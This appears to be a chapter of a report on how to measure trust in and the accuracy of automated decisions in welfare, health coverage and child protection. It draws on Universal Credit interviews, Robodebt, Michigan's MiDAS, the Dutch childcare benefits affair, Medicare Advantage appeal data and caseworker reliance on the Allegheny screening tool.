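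Interviews with people on Universal Credit help explain why claimants behave and answer as they do. Most claimants manage the benefit through an online account with a "journal" for exchanging messages with officials, who can cut their payments if they don't do what they agreed to. The interviews are mainly about this online service and the people who run it, and only partly about automated calculations, but the claimants were in much the same position as someone who has to use an AI system.

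One veteran told Young and colleagues that officials kept ignoring his journal messages, so he stopped answering theirs. He then received a warning that he would lose money unless he replied. "So I did," he said. The agency's records would show a claimant who responds to messages, but he replied only because of pressure.

In other cases, distrust made people use the system more. Another veteran wrote in the journal whenever he tried to phone, because he expected officials to deny that he had called. Someone who measured engagement by counting messages would have mistaken his distrust for enthusiasm.

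In *Precarious Experiences* (Watson, Parnaby and Kharrufa, 2024), claimants also valued the journal as proof of what officials had told them. Some advisers, who help claimants with disputes, trusted it less. They told Halliday and colleagues that they advised clients to take screenshots, and one said officials sometimes changed earlier entries after making a decision. If that is right, people with more experience of the system trusted its records less than many of those who relied on them.

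Claimants may also judge the system by something other than accuracy. Halliday and colleagues interviewed 12 senior officials and 19 advisers, as well as the 19 claimants, about what makes the process acceptable. Officials thought of Universal Credit as a service that should be clear, quick and easy to use. Advisers wanted people to receive what the law entitles them to. Claimants talked mostly about dignity, including whether officials listened, kept their promises and took responsibility for their own mistakes.

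These priorities could explain why the claimants in the experiments were less willing to accept AI even when it was fast. If they care most about being treated "like a human", a quicker decision from a machine may offer them little. This explanation is uncertain because the interviews and the experiments involved different people, and the interviewees also complained about slow replies. These priorities also make any trust score harder to interpret. A claimant may report high trust in a system that underpays her because she likes her caseworker, or low trust in a system that pays her correctly because she receives curt messages.

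Trust could also last only as long as a claim stayed simple. A veteran who had earlier found the journal straightforward later learned that the system had put his income at £2,600 a month, far more than he earned. It had counted two monthly wages in a single assessment period, but nobody explained this to him at the time. The rule that caused the error was already in place when he was satisfied, but it had not yet affected him. An agency should therefore ask separately about people who have had a payment change unexpectedly or tried to correct an error.

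Help from a person could restore trust. One couple had found claiming benefits so stressful that they developed severe anxiety. Over several years, an official who supported veterans visited them, rearranged an appointment and helped them apply for other benefits. They came to think that the system had improved. Their trust may have been fully warranted, but much of it was trust in him, and it might not last if a chatbot replaced him.

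Watson and colleagues gathered the views of 77 people, 11 through interviews and 66 through an online survey. Participants were so wary of repercussions that the researchers left identifying labels off their quotations, in case the government combined them with its own records. Even in a careful study, fear of reprisal can affect whether people take part and what they say, and those who are most afraid will be missing from the results.

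Some participants were ambivalent. They worried that officials would use more detailed data to investigate them, but one said they would be happier if extra help came from the government department itself, and added, "I can't quite believe I've said that". A single rating from 1 to 7 could not convey both feelings.

### Consent from people who trust the government

For a small study in Norway, *Exploring citizens’ stances on AI in public services*, Schmager, Grøder and colleagues built a prototype of a public welfare website. The website asked users to let an AI model predict how long their sick leave would last, so that caseworkers could focus on those who needed help. It explained which data the model would use and how, and said that users could object without giving a reason and without any consequences.

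Nineteen of the 20 participants agreed, although nobody had to. Their agreement may be weaker evidence of trust than it appears, because some consented without reading all the information. One said, "I don't have time to read all this, but I trust the government". Others described their own trust as naive.

Since these participants were relying on the government's reputation, they would probably have agreed just as readily to a much less accurate model. Their consent is therefore weak evidence about the model, although their trust in the government may be well founded. That trust resembles the quiet trust researchers found in Finland. A country with less trusted institutions might get a very different result from the same website.

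Schmager and colleagues chose participants who resembled Norwegians on sick leave in age, gender and education. That is better than interviewing only students, but it is not the same as interviewing people who are on sick leave and need the money. The participants were testing a prototype, so a wrong prediction could not affect them. The difference between these participants and actual claimants may matter, because in Dong and colleagues' UK study, even people who had claimed other benefits misjudged current claimants.

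### The Information Commissioner's inquiry

Official inquiries can also fail to consult people who cannot opt out. In January 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, announced that its inquiry into algorithms in welfare and social care had found no evidence that they harmed benefit claimants or cost them money. It said it had consulted technology suppliers, a sample of local authorities and the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Universal Credit, but did not mention claimants or their advisers.

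A finding of no evidence of harm should reassure people only to the extent that the inquiry would have detected harm if there had been any. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks an algorithm is as likely to be harming claimants as not. If the inquiry would detect harm 90 percent of the time, finding no evidence lowers the probability of harm from 50 to about 9 percent. If it would detect harm only 30 percent of the time, the probability falls to about 41 percent.

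Suppliers and councils may well not know about harm. A claimant who gives up after a wrongful refusal may never tell the council why, and the supplier may never hear of her. Suppliers and councils also have an incentive not to admit harm, since doing so could cost them money.

The regulator still had good reasons to consult these organisations, because they know what data an algorithm uses and whether an official reviews its output. Most claimants cannot find this out, and some of the veterans could not tell whether a message came from a person or a machine. Asking claimants whether an algorithm had harmed them would therefore be of little use. An inquiry could instead ask claimants and their advisers about decisions they believe were wrong, then use the organisations' records to find out whether an algorithm contributed.

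### Whether everyone should have a say

Some would object that a public system is accountable to all citizens, not only its users, because taxpayers fund it and anyone might need it one day. Schmager and colleagues base their study on a social contract, in which public bodies get their legitimacy from the consent of society as a whole and have to balance individual interests against the common good. The officials Halliday and colleagues interviewed made a similar point, since they had to consider fraud and the whole caseload as well as the individual claimant.

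Neither claimants nor taxpayers are neutral judges of a benefit system. If only claimants' trust counted, an agency could raise its score by approving every application, including false ones. Dong and colleagues accept that public preferences legitimately shape the laws under which such systems operate, and do not conclude that governments should wait until AI is perfect.

This objection supports asking citizens what a benefit system should do, but it gives no reason to treat their trust as evidence that the system is doing it. Citizens can reasonably decide how much to spend on housing benefit and how strictly to check for fraud, though most cannot know whether last month's awards were correct. An agency can respect the roles of both citizens and claimants by publishing the public's and the claimants' scores separately, with the number of respondents for each, and never averaging them.

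An agency should also check why the public supports a system. Many non-claimants may favour faster AI decisions partly because they believe claimants want them, and the experiments show that non-claimants tend to overestimate how much claimants do. The agency could tell a random half of its non-claimant respondents what claimants prefer, then ask both halves whether they support the system. If support was clearly lower in the informed half, part of the public's approval would rest on a mistake about what claimants want.

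## Whether few complaints mean few errors

People who cannot leave a system can still complain or appeal, even though surveys may miss them. An agency that receives few complaints and appeals may therefore conclude that it makes few mistakes. That conclusion is justified only if most people who receive a wrong decision end up in the agency's records of complaints and appeals, and they can drop out at several points before then.

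### From a wrong decision to a recorded appeal

Suppose the housing agency makes 10,000 decisions in a year, and 1,600 of them are wrong at the claimant's expense. With invented but plausible shares at each step, the errors might dwindle like this:

| Step | Share who get past it | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant notices the error | 50% | 800 |
| She knows she can challenge it | 60% | 480 |
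| She can afford the time | 50% | 240 |
| She does not fear the consequences | 80% | 192 |
| The agency records that she was right | 83% | 160 |

A claimant can hardly miss an outright refusal, but an award that is £10 too low looks much like a correct one. If she does notice the error, she has to know that she can appeal and by what date. She may then have to collect payslips from three employers while her rent is overdue. She may also worry that an appeal will prompt the agency to go through her whole claim. A caseworker who corrects her award after an angry phone call might log the correction as a change of circumstances, so the error would never appear in the appeal figures. The table leaves out errors in claimants' favour, which both appeals and surveys miss.

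Small differences between groups add up over these steps. Suppose claimants with poor English are ten percentage points less likely to get past each of the first four steps. Of 1,600 errors in their cases, about 75 would end up recorded as successful appeals, compared with 160 for everyone else. Even if the agency made twice as many errors in their cases, it would record slightly fewer successful appeals from them than from everyone else. If it compared the two groups by their appeals, it would conclude that it treated both about equally well.

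### What appeal figures leave open

The agency cannot see the 1,600 errors. Its records show that claimants appealed against 200 decisions, or 2 percent, and that 160 of those appeals succeeded, or 80 percent. If every decision that nobody appealed was correct, the error rate is 160 in 10,000, or 1.6 percent. If every one of them was wrong, there are 160 + 9,800 errors, and the rate is 99.6 percent. Appeals alone cannot rule out anything in between. In general,

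error rate = share appealed × share of appeals that succeed + share not appealed × error rate among those

The error rate among decisions that nobody appealed is unknown, so the range of possible overall error rates is as wide as the share of decisions not appealed. If 2% of decisions are appealed, the range is 98 percentage points wide, and doubling the number of appeals would narrow it only to 96.

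An evaluator can narrow the range by assuming that people appeal mainly when they have a good case. Unappealed decisions should then be wrong no more often than appealed ones, which lowers the upper limit to 80 percent. But the assumption may be false, since the people the agency treats worst may also be the least able to appeal.

An agency can estimate its error rate far better if it also reviews a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed. Suppose people appeal 2 percent of decisions, and 80 percent of those turn out to be wrong. If reviewers check 400 unappealed decisions and find that 60, or 15 percent, are wrong, the estimated overall error rate is 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.15, or about 16 percent, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points. Appeals would then have revealed only about a tenth of the agency's errors.

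Appeal figures also depend on how hard it is to appeal. If the agency halved the time allowed for an appeal, the number of successful appeals could fall sharply even if the software kept making the same mistakes.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple arithmetic rule, not a learned model, to raise debts against people who had received welfare payments. The judge Emilios Kyrou explains the rule in a 2024 speech, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. The department took the income a person's employer had reported to the tax office, spread it evenly over the fortnights in the period, and compared the result with what the person had declared for each fortnight.

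For example, a student might earn $1,300 a fortnight for ten fortnights and then claim benefits for the remaining sixteen, correctly declaring no income. If her employer reported the $13,000 as earnings for the whole year, averaging would attribute $500 to every fortnight, and she would appear to have hidden that amount each fortnight she was on benefits.

The scheme began in July 2015 and moved online in 2016. The government stopped raising debts solely by averaging in November 2019 and closed the scheme in June 2020. The New Daily (2023) reports that the scheme wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people.

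The department knew before the first letter went out that averaging was inaccurate. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, which condenses the findings of the 2023 Royal Commission, describes an internal analysis from 2014 in which just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount that staff calculated by hand. Some of the differences may have been small, so this does not mean that 95 percent of people owed nothing.

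Once the scheme was running, if someone did not answer the department's letter, the department assumed that they had been overpaid, raised a debt and added a 10 percent "recovery fee". About 60 percent of the people in a 2015 pilot did not respond. Disadvantage, disability or distress left some recipients unable to reply, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

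This made one of the scheme's main statistics almost meaningless. The department announced that about 80 percent of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20 percent an error rate. Suppose that 60 percent of people did not reply, as in the pilot, and that half of those who did reply cleared themselves. The 60 percent who did not reply and the 20 percent who replied without clearing themselves would then add up to 80 percent, however few of them owed anything. If fewer people had replied, the figure would have been higher and the scheme would have looked more accurate.

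The Attorney-General's Department records that the volume of complaints in late 2016 and early 2017 strained the department's complaints system. The government responded partly by singling out recipients who had complained in the media, which gave anyone else thinking of complaining good reason to be afraid. The Royal Commission found that the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, had abused his power by using information about recipients to discourage criticism.

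People who appealed usually won, but few others learned of it. Between 2016 and 2022, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal made 431 first-level decisions that questioned the legal basis of averaging and about 114 that accepted it. The tribunal held these hearings in private and did not publish the decisions. According to Kyrou, the department challenged none of the decisions against it and kept using averaging. One recommendation against a challenge, from May 2018, included a warning that challenging the decision would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

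The 431 decisions come to fewer than one for every 880 people from whom the government wrongly took money. The count excludes people who settled or won an internal review, so it understates how many objected successfully. Even so, a minister who saw only the number of tribunal losses would not have known how large the problem was.

When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme in 2017, officials withheld a 2014 legal opinion that averaging was inconsistent with the law. The departments then cited the Ombudsman's report in the scheme's defence. Two Federal Court cases, brought in 2019 by recipients Ms Masterton and Deanna Amato, finally ended averaging. The cases led the government to ask its own senior lawyers whether the scheme was legal, and they advised that the government had no properly arguable defence to Amato's claim. The Royal Commission concluded that individual reviews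 "could make no impression" on a failure of this size.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency also relied on programmed rules, in a system called MiDAS. From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS could find a claimant guilty of fraud without any human review. When a claimant's information did not match an employer's, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, and it could treat a missing reply as grounds for finding fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking because they no longer received benefits. The penalty could reach four times the disputed amount, and claimants had 30 days to challenge a finding they might not have seen.

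During those 22 months, the number of fraud findings and the income from penalties rose steeply. Both would rise whether the system was catching more cheats or accusing more innocent people. Claimants' lawyers, journalists and a federal lawsuit filed in 2015 exposed the problem, and the agency then reviewed its old decisions.

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share that did not hold up |
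|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

About 44,000 of the 62,784 findings (70 percent) were wrong. Some of the people wrongly accused may still have been overpaid by mistake, since the review covered only whether they had committed fraud. The table suggests that human involvement helped, although staff may have handled different kinds of case. Even so, an error rate of 44 percent is far too high for accusations of fraud.

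The review was in effect a very late outcome audit. If the error rate was already 85 percent in the first month, the agency would have found about 85 mistakes by checking 100 of that month's automatic findings at random.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, parents' failed appeals gave false reassurance that decisions about childcare benefits were correct. The tax authority often reclaimed a full year's benefit from a family over a small fault, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution. The country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, and later acknowledged that it had done so for too long.

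The bounds calculation assumes that the body hearing appeals decides them correctly. If 2 percent of parents appeal and only 5 percent of them win, the known error rate is 0.1 percent, and the agency appears very accurate. But if the court and the agency share a mistaken view of the law, a lost appeal is no evidence that the original decision was correct. A random review would also miss these errors if the reviewers applied the same rule.

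In the affair, a learned model influenced whom officials investigated, while the harsh demand for full repayment came from the tax authority's reading of the law. From 2013 the authority used the model, which learned from past applications, to score new ones for risk, and officials checked those with high scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials also picked out many families without the model, for example by investigating everyone who used a childminding agency they suspected.

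The compensation scheme covers benefits from 2005 to 2019, so the fault lasted far longer than Robodebt. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of about 230 families in 2017, but it took a persistent lawyer, several members of parliament and reporters at Trouw and RTL Nieuws to show how widespread such treatment was. A parliamentary committee described an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

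### Denials of care in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare, the American public health coverage for older and disabled people. They require doctors to get approval before some treatments, a process called prior authorisation. Some insurers use AI to help review these requests. Regulators collect data on appeals, but the current figures do not identify which denials involved AI, so they cannot be used to measure its accuracy.

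KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by a health policy research organisation, gives these totals:

- Insurers decided 52.8 million requests and denied 4.1 million of them, or 7.7 percent, in full or in part.
- Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials.
- Insurers overturned 80.7 percent of the denials that people appealed, in full or in part.

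Insurers therefore reversed about 9 percent of all denials (0.115 × 0.807). People did not appeal about 3.6 million denials, and nobody knows how many an insurer would have reversed. If people had appealed every denial, the share reversed could have been anywhere from 9 to 98 percent.

A reversal also does not prove that the insurer made a mistake. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked necessary documents. The insurer could then have been right to deny it on the evidence it had, though the patient would still have waited longer for care.

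The newest figures are insurers' 2025 results, which a federal rule required them to publish. According to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 percent of standard requests and overturned 67 percent of the denials that people appealed. These figures cover fewer insurers and exclude urgent requests, so they do not establish that reversals fell from 81 to 67 percent in a year.

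The rule requires insurers to report percentages but not the counts used to calculate them. An insurer that reports overturning 67 percent of appealed denials might have received three appeals or 300,000. One that reports 0 percent does not have to say whether it rejected every appeal or received none. Nobody can calculate bounds from these percentages, because that requires the share of denials that people appealed.

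The appeals process affects the reversal rate. Insurers overturned 47 percent of appealed denials in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43 percent in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. In Medicare Advantage, unlike in the other two, a case goes automatically to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds its own denial. Federal inspectors have suggested that this encourages Medicare Advantage insurers to review appeals more carefully. If so, Medicare Advantage's higher reversal rate partly reflects a better appeals process.

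### Finding faults from patterns in reversals

Defenders of appeals data can accept that the totals are weak evidence of the overall error rate and still argue that the pattern of reversals is one of the fastest ways to find where a system is going wrong.

Suppose a new release of the housing portal miscalculates awards for people with two jobs. Successful appeals from this group rise from 2 a month to 20, while those from other claimants stay the same. The agency can see within weeks which calculation to check. An annual audit of 600 decisions might include only a dozen people with two jobs, and its results could be a year away.

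HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found this pattern in American requests to move patients from hospital to a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and therapy. It examined requests from June 2024 at 19 insurers, which covered about 86 percent of Medicare Advantage enrolment, according to the clinicians' association PALTmed (2026). The insurers denied 12 percent of the requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18 percent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of the appealed denials.

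Insurers reversed denials much less often for other kinds of care after a hospital stay. ASHE, an association for hospital engineers, cites a companion study in which insurers reversed 36 percent of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43 percent for inpatient rehabilitation. The difference suggests that insurers' first reviews of nursing requests in particular were flawed. HHS OIG concluded that insurers had initially refused some patients care they needed, and it was also concerned about the denials that nobody appealed.

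The inspectors knew who had made each decision, so they could compare contractors with insurers. The contractor naviHealth, owned by UnitedHealth, handled half of the nursing requests. It denied 14 percent of them, compared with 11 percent for insurers that did the work themselves, and insurers reversed 97 percent of its denials on appeal. But the reversal rate was 95 percent overall, so the problem went beyond one contractor. Nursing home residents had 40 percent of their requests denied, compared with 11 percent for everyone else. There may be a medical reason for some of that gap, and the inspectors asked the regulator to find out.

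When decisions follow a simple rule, even one appeal can reveal an error that affects many people. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Australian tribunal, held that averaged income could not prove that a person had been overpaid. His reasoning applied to every debt based on averaging alone, however few people had appealed. The department could have acted on it more than two and a half years before it stopped averaging. A reversal is less informative about a learned model, because a model's mistake in one case may not show which other cases it got wrong. An evaluator would usually need many reversals, with details of each case, to see what they had in common.

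A cluster of reversals on appeal can indicate a fault, but the lack of one is little evidence that decisions are sound. If claimants who speak poor English rarely appeal, a fault that affects only them may never produce a cluster. The agency should therefore treat a sudden rise in reversals as a warning, and also check a random sample of decisions in groups that don't appeal.

### Figures a regulator should require

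To estimate how many errors a system makes and find their causes, a regulator needs more than an appeal rate. It should require an agency or insurer to report:

- the number of decisions and the number of people affected, as well as percentages
- how many people challenged a decision and how each challenge ended, including settlements, withdrawals and informal corrections
- the reason for each reversal, with new documents kept separate from mistakes in the original decision
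- how many people did not reply to a letter, separately from those who accepted its contents
- all of these by type of case, group of claimants, contractor and software version
- the error rate in a random sample of decisions that nobody challenged, including approvals

Counts matter because percentages alone can make similar insurers look very different. In 2024 UnitedHealth and Elevance each denied about 13 prior authorisation requests for every 100 members. UnitedHealth denied 12.8 percent of its requests and Elevance 4.2 percent, because UnitedHealth received one request per member and Elevance received three.

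If a regulator counts only the cases an agency loses, the agency can hide a weakness by settling with anyone who seems likely to win. Soon after Masterton sued over her Robodebt, the department recalculated the debt. The Royal Commission found that the department's strategy was to avoid a ruling on whether income averaging was lawful.

Important losses should also be public. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-level decisions that reach significant conclusions of law. It also recommended that the government consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. The new tribunal opened in October 2024 with a duty to publish such decisions, and its president must tell ministers about systemic problems. Kyrou would like to think that, under these rules, the tribunal would have taken steps to address Robodebt by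 March 2017, although he acknowledges the department could have tried to settle the test case.

In the United States, HHS OIG wants the regulator to regularly collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor. The regulator is testing more detailed data collection in 2026 and, according to KFF, expects to extend it to all Medicare Advantage plans in 2027.

A regulator should be careful about turning any of these figures into a target. If it penalises insurers for a high reversal rate, they can lower the rate by rejecting more appeals. If it penalises an agency for the number of appeals, the agency can reduce that number by making its appeal form longer. The error rate among unchallenged decisions is harder to manipulate, as long as someone outside the agency draws the sample and reviews the cases. At an hour per case, reviewing 400 decisions would take one person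 about ten weeks.

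## Whether staff who must use a tool can still tell good advice from bad

Staff stop some wrong decisions before they need an appeal. A caseworker may have to open an AI tool for every claim but still be free to reject its advice. Managers often track the agreement rate (the share of advice that staff follow) or the override rate (the share they reject), but neither measures whether staff are rejecting the bad advice.

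### Two offices with the same agreement rate

Suppose two housing offices use the same tool. It advises staff to pay or refuse each claim, and it is right in 80 cases out of 100. Both offices follow its advice 80 percent of the time.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 78 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 2 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Advice followed overall | 80% | 80% |
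| Decisions that are right | 96% | 68% |

Office B rejects a fifth of the correct advice and a fifth of the wrong advice, perhaps because managers expect staff to show some independence. It makes 32 mistakes, but would have made only 20 if it had followed the tool every time.

Staff in Office A show what researchers call appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe it as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Measuring it requires both the share of correct advice that staff accept and the share of wrong advice that they reject. Staff in Office A accept 97.5 percent of correct advice and reject 90 percent of wrong advice. In Office B, the figures are 80 and 20 percent. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

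Office A accepts 97.5 percent of correct advice and 10 percent of wrong advice, while Office B accepts both equally often. The difference between the two acceptance rates is close to a measure of warranted trust, because trust is warranted only if it changes when the system's trustworthiness does. If an update left the tool right only 60 percent of the time, Office A's agreement rate would fall to about 63 percent, which would alert its managers, while Office B's would stay at 80 percent.

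### A fault in Allegheny County

Staff at the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, using county records to predict outcomes such as whether a child will enter foster care. If the predicted risk of foster care reaches 18, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

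For more than a year, a technical fault gave the tool some wrong inputs. For example, database queries returned zeros where there should have been records, so some families' scores were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores the tool should have shown. Researchers could not ethically have introduced these errors on purpose, because the cases involved real children.

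| Reports | Share that staff investigated |
|---|---|
| Labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Other reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | around 30% |

Staff investigated reports whose scores were too low about twice as often as other reports in the same range. If they had simply followed the number on the screen, the last two rows would be the same. Their suspicions were often justified. After visiting the families, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

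Staff were not as good at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 57 percent of the reports that the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory, and below the highest scores they showed no clear tendency to correct overestimates. Some of these labels were probably only slightly wrong, since a family with a displayed score of 18 might have deserved a 17, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to override them. But an overestimate can send an investigator to a family's home without good reason, so these parents had less protection than the children whose risk the tool had missed.

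The fault was close to a direct test of warranted trust because it changed the accuracy of individual scores while the rules for using them stayed the same. But it tested whether screeners followed the scores, which De-Arteaga and colleagues warn against treating as trust. A screener may believe the score and still decide that a recent investigation makes another one unnecessary.

Among reports that should have received the mandatory label, staff investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. This result is hard to interpret, because people who never looked at the score would have produced it too. But staff evidently did not ignore the tool altogether, because after its launch they investigated 71 percent of these high-risk reports, up from 58 percent, while the overall rate stayed at around 45 percent. They seem to have used the score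 without letting it override what they had heard on the phone or read in the files.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think two conditions probably helped. Staff could still look at the original records, and they had learned to judge reports before the tool existed. The second may not last. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. As senior staff leave, an agency's agreement rate could rise even if the tool doesn't improve. Managers might mistake this for growing trust when it was entrenched reliance, like that of the hospital that let its typists go.

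### When people disagree about the right answer

Staff also departed from the Allegheny tool in ways that reduced racial disparities. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared staff decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every report that scored 15 or more. The investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children under that policy, compared with 9 points higher under the actual decisions.

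After the county supplied corrected data, the same researchers repeated the analysis. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) put the gap at 17.9 points for the tool alone and 7.1 points for staff using it, compared with 7.8 points for staff before the tool was introduced. Staff therefore seem to have kept the tool's larger disparity out of their decisions, but the gap in their own decisions was barely smaller than before.

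Before the correction, the tool alone would have been right for 51.0 percent of children, while staff were right for 46.5 percent. After it, the tool scored 48.4 percent and staff 50.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer tell which was more accurate.

Better data would not fully settle the matter, because the two analyses had no independent record of which children needed protection. They counted a decision to investigate as right if the county removed the child from home within two years or received another report within two months. An investigation can change the chance of either event. Staff were also mainly trying to judge whether a child was safe now, while the tool predicted outcomes over two years. An override could therefore be a good decision about immediate safety even if it was a mistake by the tool's standard.

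This makes appropriate reliance harder to measure in child protection than in housing benefit. It also limits what we can learn from the fault, because a "correct" score was only the score the tool would have produced with the right inputs.

### When managers watch the override rate

In 2021 some of the same researchers watched Allegheny's hotline staff at work and interviewed 13 of them. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports that an internal analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode mandatory labels. Nobody knew of an official limit, but staff felt they had crossed an unspoken one in some months. Some said they had at times agreed with the score against their own judgement. One supervisor explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

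Overriding was also more work than agreeing. A supervisor who decided against investigating a mandatory case had to write down the reasons. The tool's designers meant this step to encourage reflection, but staff found it tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. Some who sent in criticisms got replies explaining why the score was right, and they eventually gave up. Staff believed they had come to disagree with the tool less often, partly for this reason. A manager who looked only at how often staff overrode the tool could have mistaken their resignation for trust.

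A simple calculation shows how a penalty removes the information in an override rate. Assume that caseworkers who are free to choose override 10 percent of correct advice and 80 percent of wrong advice. If the tool is right 90 percent of the time, they override

0.90 × 10% + 0.10 × 80% = 17%

of its advice. If a bad update makes it right only 70 percent of the time, the rate rises to 31 percent, which is a clear warning. Now managers announce that any team with more than 5 percent overrides will have to explain itself. If every team stops at 5 percent, the rate will be the same before and after the update. The remaining overrides may be well chosen, since staff will save them for the worst advice, but counting them will not reveal the fault.

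Staff under pressure may also work around a tool instead of overriding it. In Allegheny, some ran the score without a family member and then again with that person included, to see how much it changed. One screener avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when entering them, to avoid raising the score unfairly. If staff change the inputs until they can accept the score, they will be recorded as agreeing with advice they helped produce.

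An agency can use such workarounds as an indicator by logging how often staff rerun the tool on the same case and what they change between runs. Repeated runs may indicate doubt, but the screener may also have learned something new or be curious about how the tool works, so the agency would have to ask staff why they reran it. Curiosity was a common motive in Allegheny, where the designers had told staff little about the model because they feared staff would manipulate it. One supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs, and a count of overrides would not have recorded this possible fault.

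### Why people reject or ignore advice

Overrides can also have little to do with the quality of the advice. In July 2020 Pennsylvania's criminal courts began using a tool that estimates whether a defendant will be convicted of another crime. When the estimated risk is low or high, it recommends that the judge seek more information, typically a report on the defendant's background. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges and found that almost all ignored the tool. Only two said they consulted it regularly, and neither could remember it ever affecting a decision to order a report.

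Many judges had no use for this tool. They already had settled habits about when to order a report, and in many counties the reports contained little that they couldn't learn by talking to the defendant. Several did not know where on the sentencing form the recommendation appeared. Distrust mattered less. Some judges had doubts about bias or about reducing a person to a number, but a slight majority supported using risk assessment somewhere in the criminal justice system. One "cheerleader" for risk assessment preferred the more detailed tool that his or her county already used.

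An agreement rate would have been misleading here. Some judges ordered a report in every trial case, so they would have "followed" every recommendation to order one without seeing it. Others almost never ordered reports, so they would have appeared to distrust the tool deeply. Recruitment probably favoured judges interested in such tools, so ignoring the tool may have been even more common among the judges Pruss did not reach.

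Prejudice is a more serious reason to be suspicious of overrides. Pruss cites research on a Kentucky tool meant to help judges decide whom to release before trial. Judges rejected its recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which increased racial disparities. In Virginia, judges gave Black defendants harsher sentences than others with the same risk score. But Virginia judges' overrides also spared some young people the longer sentences the tool would have produced. A single override rate would count harmful and helpful overrides together.

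People may also reject a tool to protect their jobs. Pruss describes ethnographic studies by Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin in which police officers and legal professionals feared that new software would monitor their performance and restrict their discretion. Some delayed using it or entered useless data. A caseworker who expects her agency to replace her with its software has a similar reason to show that her judgment is better than the software's.

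Critics of human discretion can fairly conclude from these cases that an agency should check overrides instead of assuming they are wise, but the cases don't justify discouraging all overrides. Caseworkers who override out of prejudice or fear for their jobs will reject a lot of correct advice, which will lower the first of the two measures of appropriate reliance. Because reviewers may share the prejudice, the agency should also compare overrides between groups.

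### Two trials with different patterns of agreement

A randomised trial in Colorado shows that a tool can be useful even when people hardly seem to follow it. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied teams of about five child protection workers who decided which families to investigate. The teams could see a score predicting a child's risk of entering foster care for about half of 4,681 children, chosen at random. They did not have to consult the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73 percent of cases when it was available.

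Children in the group with scores later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. That result alone could be due to chance (p = 0.068), but a combined index of harm based on six kinds of hospital visit was also lower, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). When the team tried to see a score but the tool was temporarily unavailable, the children did about as well as those in the group without scores. This supports the view that seeing the score made the difference.

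The teams investigated at nearly the same rate with the tool as without it, both overall and at every level of risk. An evaluator who measured agreement with the tool would have concluded that it had no effect. Grimon and Mills suggest that it helped by summarising the family's history, which let the teams concentrate on the new allegation and on what had changed at home. The notes from the teams' discussions fit that explanation.

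*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a trial with 4,752 referrals that randomly gave scores to supervisors in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw the scores arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell. Decisions moved towards the scores in this trial but not in the Colorado one, and children seem to have benefited in both.

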